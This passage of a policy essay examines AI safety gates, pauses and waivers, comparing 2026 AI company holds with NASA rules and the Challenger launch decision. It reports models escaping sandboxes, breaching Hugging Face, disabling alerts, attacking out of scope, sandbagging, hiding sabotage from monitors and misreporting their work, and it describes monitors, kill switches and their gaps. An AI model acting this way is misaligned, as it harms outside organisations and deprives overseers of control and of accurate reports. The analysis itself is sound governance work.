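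People may then stop taking the holds seriously. If one hold in 20 is justified, a company has about an even chance of going through 13 needless ones in a row. Its managers will be under pressure to waive the next one, although it is just as likely to be justified as the others.

Better control can make a narrower margin acceptable. NASA used a safety factor of 1.4 for spacecraft to save weight. To compensate, it updated software on launch day to limit loads during ascent, restricted re-entry, and used instruments to check the engineers' models against flight data. An AI developer could prepare safeguards before it needs them. If this cut the delay in the earlier example from four months to two, the developer could stop at 71% of the danger level instead of 50%, with the same protection.

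Listing each allowance separately in the rule would also help. A manager who wanted a narrower margin would then have to say which allowance was too large and give evidence for reducing it.

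## What happened when AI companies applied their gates?

Most public detail about how AI companies use their gates comes from OpenAI, which published long accounts of its holds in 2026, so the cases below may reflect its practices more than the industry's. They show what staff saw, which rule applied, and what had to change before work resumed.

### Early warnings in 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because of the model's test results. According to Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Anthropic reported "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway". The company's policy required ASL-3 once a model crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed it, but applied the protections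 as a precaution. They included measures against theft of the model's weights and against universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests.

Anthropic treated an unresolved question as if the answer were bad, as launch teams do when they lack evidence about lightning. But it could apply the safeguards at release, so it did not announce a hold.

Google also got a warning that spring, when its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview did well enough on cyberattack tasks to pass the company's early-warning threshold. Google DeepMind's framework calls for preparing a response to such a warning, so Google did not have to withdraw the model. In both cases, the warning came from tests, before any known harm.

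### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a hold that no test had predicted. The company had built a model to work alone for very long periods and let some staff use it under monitoring. When the model met a restriction, it often looked for a way around it, whereas earlier models usually stopped.

In one evaluation, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's internal Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results on a public website. In another task, it got around a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so safeguards that judged one action at a time were not enough.

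OpenAI paused access to the model. It had to decide this on the day because its existing evaluations didn't cover the behaviour. OpenAI did not say how long the pause lasted, only that it had restored limited access several weeks before the July post.

To decide whether to restore access, staff replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved, this time with a monitor that followed each session as a whole and could pause it. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and staff rated everything the safeguards missed as low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on one machine, had it not timed out. The low rating for that command may well be right, but that depends on what else was running on the machine.

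The replay was also an imperfect test, because a model doesn't always repeat its earlier actions. A clean result could mean that the safeguards worked or that the model happened to behave differently.

The public post did no serious damage, but OpenAI could not fully take it back. Staff closed it quickly, but other participants in the contest had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. If the model had posted something dangerous, closing the post quickly would have been just as ineffective.

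### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had a warning before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and briefly stopped work in response. By 4 July, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had strained part of the research infrastructure until it failed. They had also found ways to reach the internet and shared them on an improvised message board. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Staff closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected system, which also happened to clear the message board. The evaluations then resumed, and the breach followed later that month.

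OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its staff repaired the faults they had found and restarted the evaluations. The mistake resembles the one at Pohang, where the operator injected more water after an earthquake had passed the red level. A stricter rule would have kept the evaluations paused until someone could explain why supposedly isolated agents were cooperating.

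OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have left time to stop them. But OpenAI expanded the monitoring after learning what this attack looked like, so the replay is weaker evidence of how the system would handle a different attack.

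After the breach, OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

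Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had halted aspects of development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach, although the breach had made the work more urgent.

These were holds in the strict sense, because they lasted until staff met a condition. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said people could not continue with their workloads until the training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. But OpenAI was still defining those requirements in the weeks after the breach. This was better than resuming without any, but it meant the company decided what counted as safe enough while its own research was paused.

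### Astra's release

On 7 August, after a capability test, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and planned to give outside testers security recommendations for their own riskier evaluations. On 18 August a significant number of Astra and other cyber-related workloads were still on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

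OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws during training, staff built a second test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system.

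OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement and two days after it confirmed the rating. It initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Staged release limits exposure while the company learns more, although early users bear some of the burden. OpenAI warned that its monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT the user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but in software connected directly to the model the task stops.

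The provisional warning mattered more than the final rating. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. The company started on them in August and restarted its largest training run four days before it confirmed the rating. When it confirmed the rating, it already considered Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. If it had waited for the final rating before acting, it would have spent another 25 days working on Astra under weaker controls.

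### Did Astra pass too soon?

OpenAI's own tests showed a large improvement over its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A later government test pointed the other way:

| Test | Sol | Astra | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused a request in a cyber jailbreak test | 59% | 91.5% | OpenAI |
| Tried to reach a forbidden target in a honeypot test | 56% | 0% | OpenAI |
| Completed an unrequested attack in a simulation, with cyber classifiers off | 6.3% | 29.2% | UK AI Security Institute |

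The first result means that Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, down from 41%, but a persistent attacker could still get through. If an attacker tried ten independent methods, each with an 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is about 59%. Refusals are only the first layer of protection, and OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and can ban abusive accounts.

OpenAI placed honeypots, tempting targets planted to see whether a model will go after them, around the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach. Sol went after the targets in more than half of the tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks honestly. OpenAI's announcement did not give the number of tests. If there were 100 independent tests, Astra's result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

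The UK AI Security Institute reported the third result on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release. It had tested a pre-release version of Astra. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the targets of the simulated attacks were outside the task the testers had set.

Greater skill could explain part of the rise from Sol's 6.3% to Astra's 29.2%, because a model completes an attack only if it attempts one and succeeds. If both models attempted one in half of the runs, Sol would have succeeded in about 13% of its attempts and Astra in about 58%. The rise therefore doesn't prove that Astra was more inclined to attack. But Astra attempted an attack in at least 29.2% of the runs, which is hard to reconcile with a general habit of staying within scope.

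The two sets of tests differed in their tasks and perhaps in the version of the model. Astra may also have recognised OpenAI's honeypots as tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi describes the model as highly aware of being evaluated, sometimes without mentioning this in its reasoning. Neither result shows how the released product behaves with all its safeguards on. Still, the Institute's finding suggests that OpenAI's honeypot test covered too few situations for the test alone to support a decision about scope.

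OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. It also reports that Astra's monitorability had decreased. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it could sometimes hide sabotage from OpenAI's internal monitors.

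Astra was more dangerous than Sol if it misbehaved, and also harder to monitor. Campos and colleagues' paired thresholds are meant to catch this situation. OpenAI relied on evidence that Astra misbehaved less often than Sol, and on an extra monitoring system for customers' use of tools. That judgement is defensible, but it depends heavily on behaviour tests when monitoring, the main check on those tests, had become less reliable.

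### The September pause and the 30-minute rule

In August, OpenAI adopted a rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. The rule covers likely violations of critical security boundaries. An unresolved alert therefore counts as real, and nobody has to estimate how much damage the model might do.

The rule had an early test on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet and consult an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, although staff expected the run to stop automatically, it did not, which left them confused about whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

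If this alert belonged to the most serious class, as seems likely, the shutdown came about two hours after the 30-minute limit. The sensor and the reviewer both worked. The failure came in the last step, when people had to act on the alert, so more sensitive detectors would not have fixed it.

OpenAI then went much further than the rule required by stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, teams of its own agents tried to escape from the research environments. They succeeded in several ways, using previously unknown software flaws and mistakes staff had made in setting up services. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

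The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Routes that are difficult to exploit may still exist. Finding many previously unknown flaws is also a reason to expect more, unless further searches find steadily fewer.

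Outside checks were incomplete when OpenAI resumed training. On 22 October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

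In November OpenAI introduced a system called Control Room to make stopping a run more reliable. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job receives an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. To stop a job, a researcher or a monitoring system withdraws the job's permission. The job then gets no further output from the model, even if its own code keeps running. According to OpenAI, this can take up to 35 seconds, because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests.

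If Control Room itself fails, it refuses every request. Rocket flight safety systems can similarly end a flight after losing valid tracking data. OpenAI also requires an approved safety case for every research job that involves an AI agent.

The 35 seconds begin only after the alert and the review, which could together take an hour. The long-horizon model needed about an hour to find a way out of its sandbox. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system or how many of the stops were false alarms. Without those figures, outsiders can't judge whether staff will trust the system enough to stop a valuable run.

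Monitoring also uses computing power continuously. In August, OpenAI estimated that it takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models, though this varies a lot between workloads. Over a year, that would be enough to run the same models for another 73 days. The two main training pauses of 2026 lasted 25 days in total, and a company can use idle chips for something else during a pause. Permanent safeguards may therefore use more computing power than occasional pauses leave idle.

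A company that pauses can fall behind competitors that keep working. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI wrote in a 30 November essay that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and complained that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision on 28 September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was separate from the training pause. In internal tests, before any customer could use it, the model had misreported its own actions, pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

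Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. The model was less lazy than earlier ones. A gate that measured only whether a model stays within scope would favour one that does very little, so developers also need a criterion for usefulness.

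The statement did not give a maximum acceptable number of violations. thezvi reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated the decision as a normal business one, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI clearly applied a standard before release, but outsiders can't tell whether the model missed a fixed pass mark or managers looked at the results and decided they were not good enough.

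The successor to GPT-6.1 Astra makes this question more important. OpenAI never released that model, but hoped to train later models from the same base. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, 50 days after the decision. GPT-6.2 Astra was again Critical for cybersecurity, and was the first model OpenAI released to the public at the High level for self-improvement.

It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some of them. OpenAI found that the new models had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted their refusals, though thezvi considers this only a partial remedy. OpenAI also planned to limit the version with fewer cyber refusals to a smaller group of approved users.

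OpenAI withheld one model partly for misleading users about its work, then released another that was worse than GPT-6 Astra in a related way. The released model's shortfall may have been much smaller than the withheld model's. Others could check this if OpenAI published a limit and applied it to both models on the same test.

### Reviews at each stage

By November, OpenAI had organised these practices around its three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. It requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and asks whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it will have access to.

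OpenAI's main protection changes as a model moves from research towards deployment. In research, models may not yet have finished their safety training, so OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. It now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. Staff also track signs of misbehaviour during training to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. Before Astra's internal deployment, the company added an alignment evaluation that could block the model from going further.

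Internal use gives a model more access, so its own behaviour matters more. OpenAI describes an agent that a user had told not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. Isolation would not have prevented that mistake, since the agent had legitimate access to the system.

Later stages can reveal failures that are too rare to appear earlier. If a model fails once in 10,000 tasks, 1,000 independent trials have only about a 10% chance of including a failure, while 54,000 have a chance above 99%. Staff learn about the failure only if a monitor recognises it, and by then the model already has access to something it could damage. For example, limited internal use of the long-horizon model exposed problems that the tests had missed, but the model's work became public before anyone stopped it.

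Reviewing a model at each stage also doesn't guarantee independent checks. If the reviewers use similar tests every time and the model recognises them, later reviews could miss the same problem as the first.

### Holds and limits at other companies

In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. In August Meta disclosed that a model under development had hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company misconfigured its environment, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). A company's gate therefore has to cover its contractors' computers as well as its own.

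Anthropic at first contrasted itself with OpenAI, claiming that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. These holds, like OpenAI's in the summer, came after models had already reached outside systems.

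Both companies also released some models to selected partners first. This reduces the number of people who can misuse a model, but it would not have prevented the July incidents, which happened during testing. Anthropic also restricts particular uses, and in September it reported blocking scientists from using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. This is narrower than withholding a model, and it depends on recognising the dangerous use in time.

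### Written rules and decisions on the day

The cases can be sorted by whether a company had written the criterion before it saw the sign:

| Decision | Criterion written beforehand? | Length of hold | Sign before or after outside harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic applies ASL-3 | Yes, applied as a precaution | None announced | Before |
| OpenAI pauses its long-horizon model | No | Not disclosed | After an unauthorised public post |
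| OpenAI pauses training after Hugging Face | No, mostly a response to events | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | After |
| OpenAI delays Astra | Yes, a capability threshold | 27 days from warning to release | Before any known harm |
| OpenAI pauses training in September | Only for the run that raised the alert | 11 days | After limited internet access |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | A standard, but no published pass mark | Never released | Before |
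| Anthropic halts evaluations | None known | Several weeks | After |

The clearest written criteria concerned what a model could do, and they worked before any known harm. Companies mostly imposed broad holds over behaviour after a model had already accessed something it should not have. The main exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that behaviour tests can stop a release in advance.

The written rules were less specific about how a hold should end. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had to show that Astra's safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, but it worked out many of the detailed requirements after the hold began. It also decided during the September pause how much testing and repair would be enough. Under the lightning rules, by contrast, an operator knows before the countdown how long to wait and which readings can shorten the wait.

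OpenAI now has enough experience to write some of these conditions in advance. For example, if a model in training reaches the internet without permission, the company could stop every run that depends on the same network controls. It could then wait to restart them until staff had fixed the cause and a new group of testers, given a set amount of time and computing power, had failed to get past the controls.

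## Who can say no, and who can waive the rule?

A company can set good conditions in advance and still ignore them when it decides whether to deploy. A waiver is a decision to proceed even though a criterion is not met. Most gates need a waiver procedure because no rule fits every case, but waivers can defeat the rule's purpose. This happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

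### The night before the Challenger launch

The company Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments and sealed the joints with pairs of rubber O-rings. At ignition each joint flexed, and the rings had to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber springs back more slowly. After a launch in January 1985 with the rings at 53°F (12°C), engineers found more soot than ever before behind the first ring in a joint, a sign that hot gas had got past it.

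On the evening of 27 January 1986, forecasters expected an overnight low of about 18°F, and Thiokol's engineers estimated that the shuttle's O-rings would be at about 29°F at launch. In a conference call with NASA, the engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F, because no shuttle had flown with colder ones.

NASA's managers thought the evidence was weak, partly because gas had also got past a ring at 75°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He also complained that the company was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch. The criterion was new, since the written rules set no minimum temperature for the rings.

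Thiokol's managers left the call to confer. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for waiting. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and four managers recommended the launch without the engineers' agreement. NASA's most senior launch officials never heard about the objection.

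Boisjoly and Lund later told the presidential commission on the accident that Thiokol normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they felt they had to prove it was unsafe. They couldn't, because nobody had flown with rings that cold, but for the same reason nobody could have proved it safe. The outcome therefore depended on which side had the burden of proof. Under the lightning rules, where missing evidence usually counts against launching, the shuttle would not have launched.

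### What the flight records showed

The discussion that night concentrated on flights with damaged rings. Engineers had found damage in the joints on seven flights, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and a chart of those seven shows no clear trend. But it leaves out the 16 flights without damage:

| Ring temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53°F to 63°F | 4 | 0 |
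| 66°F to 81°F | 3 | 16 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20), or about 0.4%. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the comparison was chosen after the accident, but the pattern was still a good reason to wait.

The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley did a fuller analysis in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They fitted a curve to all 23 flights, in which the chance *p* of damage to any one of the six main joint seals depends on the temperature *t* in degrees Fahrenheit:

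ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*t*

This gives each seal about a 5% chance of damage at 70°F and an 82% chance at 31°F, the launch temperature Dalal and colleagues used. At 31°F, about five of the six seals should therefore show damage. Most damaged seals had still held, so they also estimated how often damage would lead to disaster. They put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F, and at about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F.

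The coldest earlier flight was at 53°F, so these figures for 31°F depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Still, even a much smaller rise in risk would have justified waiting for a warmer day.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found a much larger disagreement about the shuttle as a whole. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100 per flight, and managers put it at about one in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The 24 earlier successes could not show which group was right, because they had a 79% chance of happening under the engineers' estimate and almost 100% under the managers'. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

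Feynman also objected to how NASA used the word "margin". On one flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. But the design allowed for no erosion at all, so the damage was evidence that engineers did not understand the joint.

### How waivers became normal

NASA had been accepting such damage for years. In 1982 it stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup, and in 1983 it waived its requirement for one. In July 1985, after gas burned through a ring in another joint, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which was supposed to stop flights until the problem was resolved. He then waived it for six flights in a row.

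The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers found unexpected damage, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. At the next review, they compared new damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Vaughan argued that most of the people involved were following NASA's procedures, so replacing a few reckless managers would not have solved the problem.

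Accounts like this benefit from hindsight. In 2002 Wade Robison, Boisjoly and two colleagues answered Edward Tufte, a specialist in statistical graphics who had blamed the engineers for not drawing a better chart. They argued that Tufte had misunderstood the engineers' reasoning and expected them to plot data they did not have that night. Vaughan's theory has a related weakness, because engineers accept many anomalies that never cause an accident, and investigators rarely write books about those.

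A rule can also be relaxed gradually without normalising deviance. The lightning panel shortened its required distances from clouds over time, but only after aircraft had measured the electric fields. If the danger had extended beyond the shorter distances, the measurements would probably have shown it. A safe shuttle landing is much weaker evidence, because most flights would succeed even with a dangerous joint.

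### Five questions for any gate

The Challenger decision suggests five questions:

| Question | Answer for Challenger |
|---|---|
| Who bears the burden of proof? | The people who wanted to wait |
| Who can veto? | Thiokol's managers, but not its engineers |
| Who can waive a rule? | The manager who also had to keep the project moving |
| Does a waiver expire? | After one flight, but renewal became routine |
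| Who outside can check? | Nobody who heard the objection in time |

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an early version of the company's rules, recommends that a risky deployment require approval from four groups, so that any one of them could veto it. It claims that this would have prevented the Challenger launch, where engineers could advise against launching but not veto it.

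That is probably too optimistic. Thiokol as a company had something close to a veto, since a senior NASA manager said on the call that he would not launch against its recommendation. The company gave way because its customer was unhappy. Someone with a veto needs to be able to use it without endangering a contract or a career, and it helps if people outside the discussion learn about the objection.

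A waiver that expires after one flight gives no protection if the same manager can renew it on the same evidence. A better rule would require each renewal to have new evidence and the approval of a more senior or independent person.

### Vetoes in OpenAI's training guidelines

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines put the burden of proof on the people who want to train a model. The guidelines call for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deployment, so OpenAI is applying the idea earlier than usual.

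*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, gives the most detailed account of the review process. Someone from another team looks for holes in the safety case, separately assesses the risk, and writes a dissent report. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

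Suppose each of three reviewers has a 60% chance of recognising a bad safety case. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one will stop the run is about 94%. If they rely on the same evidence and feel the same pressure, that chance could be as low as 60%. The dissent report is important because it gives the reviewers a second source of evidence.

The research leaders have a conflict of interest. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, they are responsible for both the training run and its safety case, and their performance reviews should reflect how they handle safety. The reviews give them a reason to be careful, but they still want the run to succeed. Lund was in a similar position when his colleague told him to think like a manager instead of an engineer.

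The guidelines also reduce how often anyone has to say no. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within the time limit, the run should pause automatically. Under the rule that OpenAI adopted in August, staff had to stop the activity themselves, and on 20 September that took them about two and a half hours. Someone could still prevent the automatic pause by acknowledging an alert and then do nothing about it.

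Under the guidelines, if staff discover something after approval that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, they should start a plan to pause every affected run. This may work better than a fixed expiry date, because a new flaw could appear the day after approval. Auditors and the board's safety committee should have enough access to check the case. The company should publish its findings after investigating a serious incident.

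These answer most of the five questions well, but only for one stage. As The Indian Express notes, the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. For deployment, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group's formal role is thus closer to that of Thiokol's engineers, who could advise but not stop the launch.

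Other companies have also kept these decisions internal. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, describes Anthropic referring high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Google DeepMind using internal safety and compliance councils.

In September OpenAI was still putting its guidelines into practice. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi thought full implementation would be a very large improvement on current practice, though perhaps still not enough.

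### Waivers because of competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes another kind of waiver, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, according to AiNews, OpenAI must confirm that the risk landscape has changed, disclose the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the industry norm.

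The argument for this clause is that one company's restraint achieves little if the same ability is available elsewhere. That is plausible for misuse. If criminals can already use a rival's model to write malware, a second model with the same ability may not lead to many more attacks.

It is less plausible when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. Suppose each company's model has a 1% chance a year of escaping control and causing a disaster. If the failures are independent, releasing the second model raises the overall chance from 1% to almost 2%, so a rival's recklessness doesn't justify relaxing the rule.

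The clause handles two of the five questions badly. OpenAI itself decides whether the four conditions are met, and none of them sets an end date for the adjustment. Requiring safeguards above the industry norm doesn't set a fixed minimum either, because the norm can fall. Two companies can each stay slightly more careful than the average while both become steadily less careful.

Anthropic went further by changing the rule itself. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Early company policies had promised to stop if safeguards fell behind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three policies it compared set conditions for halting development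 and deployment.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* he was worried that the new policy's move away from fixed thresholds could let danger build up gradually, without any one moment that set off an alarm. Vaughan describes a very similar build-up in her account of the O-rings.

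Anthropic's argument has some merit, since a company that stops can't study the newest models or influence how others build them. But every company can make the same argument. If two leading developers are equally advanced, neither has a significant lead, so under this rule neither would have to pause. The rule would therefore be weakest in a close race, when companies are most likely to cut corners.

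Later events suggest that pausing alone is less futile than the February argument implied. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September. In November, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial, given that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and said no security incident had prompted it.

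Both companies delayed voluntarily under the conditions of late 2026. Either might decide differently if a rival were about to overtake it.

### What outsiders can enforce

Both companies now let outside assessors work with their internal systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving these assessors the same kind of ongoing access an employee has, so that they could check whether it kept its commitments and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

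OpenAI made agreements with four organisations, including METR and Goodfire. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. ITPro reports that assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, depending on what each evaluation needs.

This access makes a waiver harder to hide. At Thiokol, an outsider on the call could have told NASA's senior officials about the engineers' objection. But assessors can only observe and report, whereas a bank supervisor has the backing of a regulator. thezvi also reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators full employee access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

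The White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't supply the missing authority because it is voluntary. A company that breaks it may be embarrassed but faces no legal penalty. Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

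State laws create penalties, mainly for companies that break their own rules. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the two laws already require developers to test their models and publish the results, but do not require them to hire independent evaluators regularly.

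Requiring a company to follow its own rules prevents secret waivers but not weak rules. Suppose a company's framework requires a pause when a model succeeds in at least 40% of practice attacks. If the model scores 45% and the company carries on, it may have broken the law. If the company first raises the limit to 50% and publishes its reasons, it has probably complied. California requires companies to justify a material change, but no official has to approve the change. The law could even discourage ambitious promises, since it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague one.

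Companies can also separate the rules they must follow from the ones they say they follow. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework for internal practices that go beyond the law. thezvi complains that Anthropic did the same, writing one framework for SB 53 and another for its own use. Separate documents are reasonable when the rules differ in scope, but they may let a company waive the stricter one without legal consequence.

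The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have set a legal threshold by prohibiting developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated a version that was closer to California's and left out this prohibition. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI supported the New York and California measures and Illinois's SB 315, another state measure for frontier developers, and wanted all three to become a common baseline for a federal law. He also acknowledged that frontier companies largely set their own rules.

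The EU's AI Act gives outsiders more power. Companies still define their own risk tiers, but the European Commission can evaluate a model, require safeguards, and restrict the model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the clearest outside veto in current law, but it concerns the European market, so the Commission would find it much harder to reach a model that a company uses only inside its American offices.

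The American government has stopped models too. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. So a government can act without a dedicated AI law. A law could add a published condition for acting, so that companies know in advance what would lead to a hold and officials can't impose one for unrelated political reasons.

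### Proposals for a legal threshold

Three American proposals would set such a condition in different ways:

| Proposal | When could the government block a model? | Who would decide? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk" | The commerce secretary |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | The model poses a foreseeable and imminent danger of damage above $1 billion, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
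| Amodei's essay, November 2026 | The model's capabilities pass set limits without matching safeguards | Left open |

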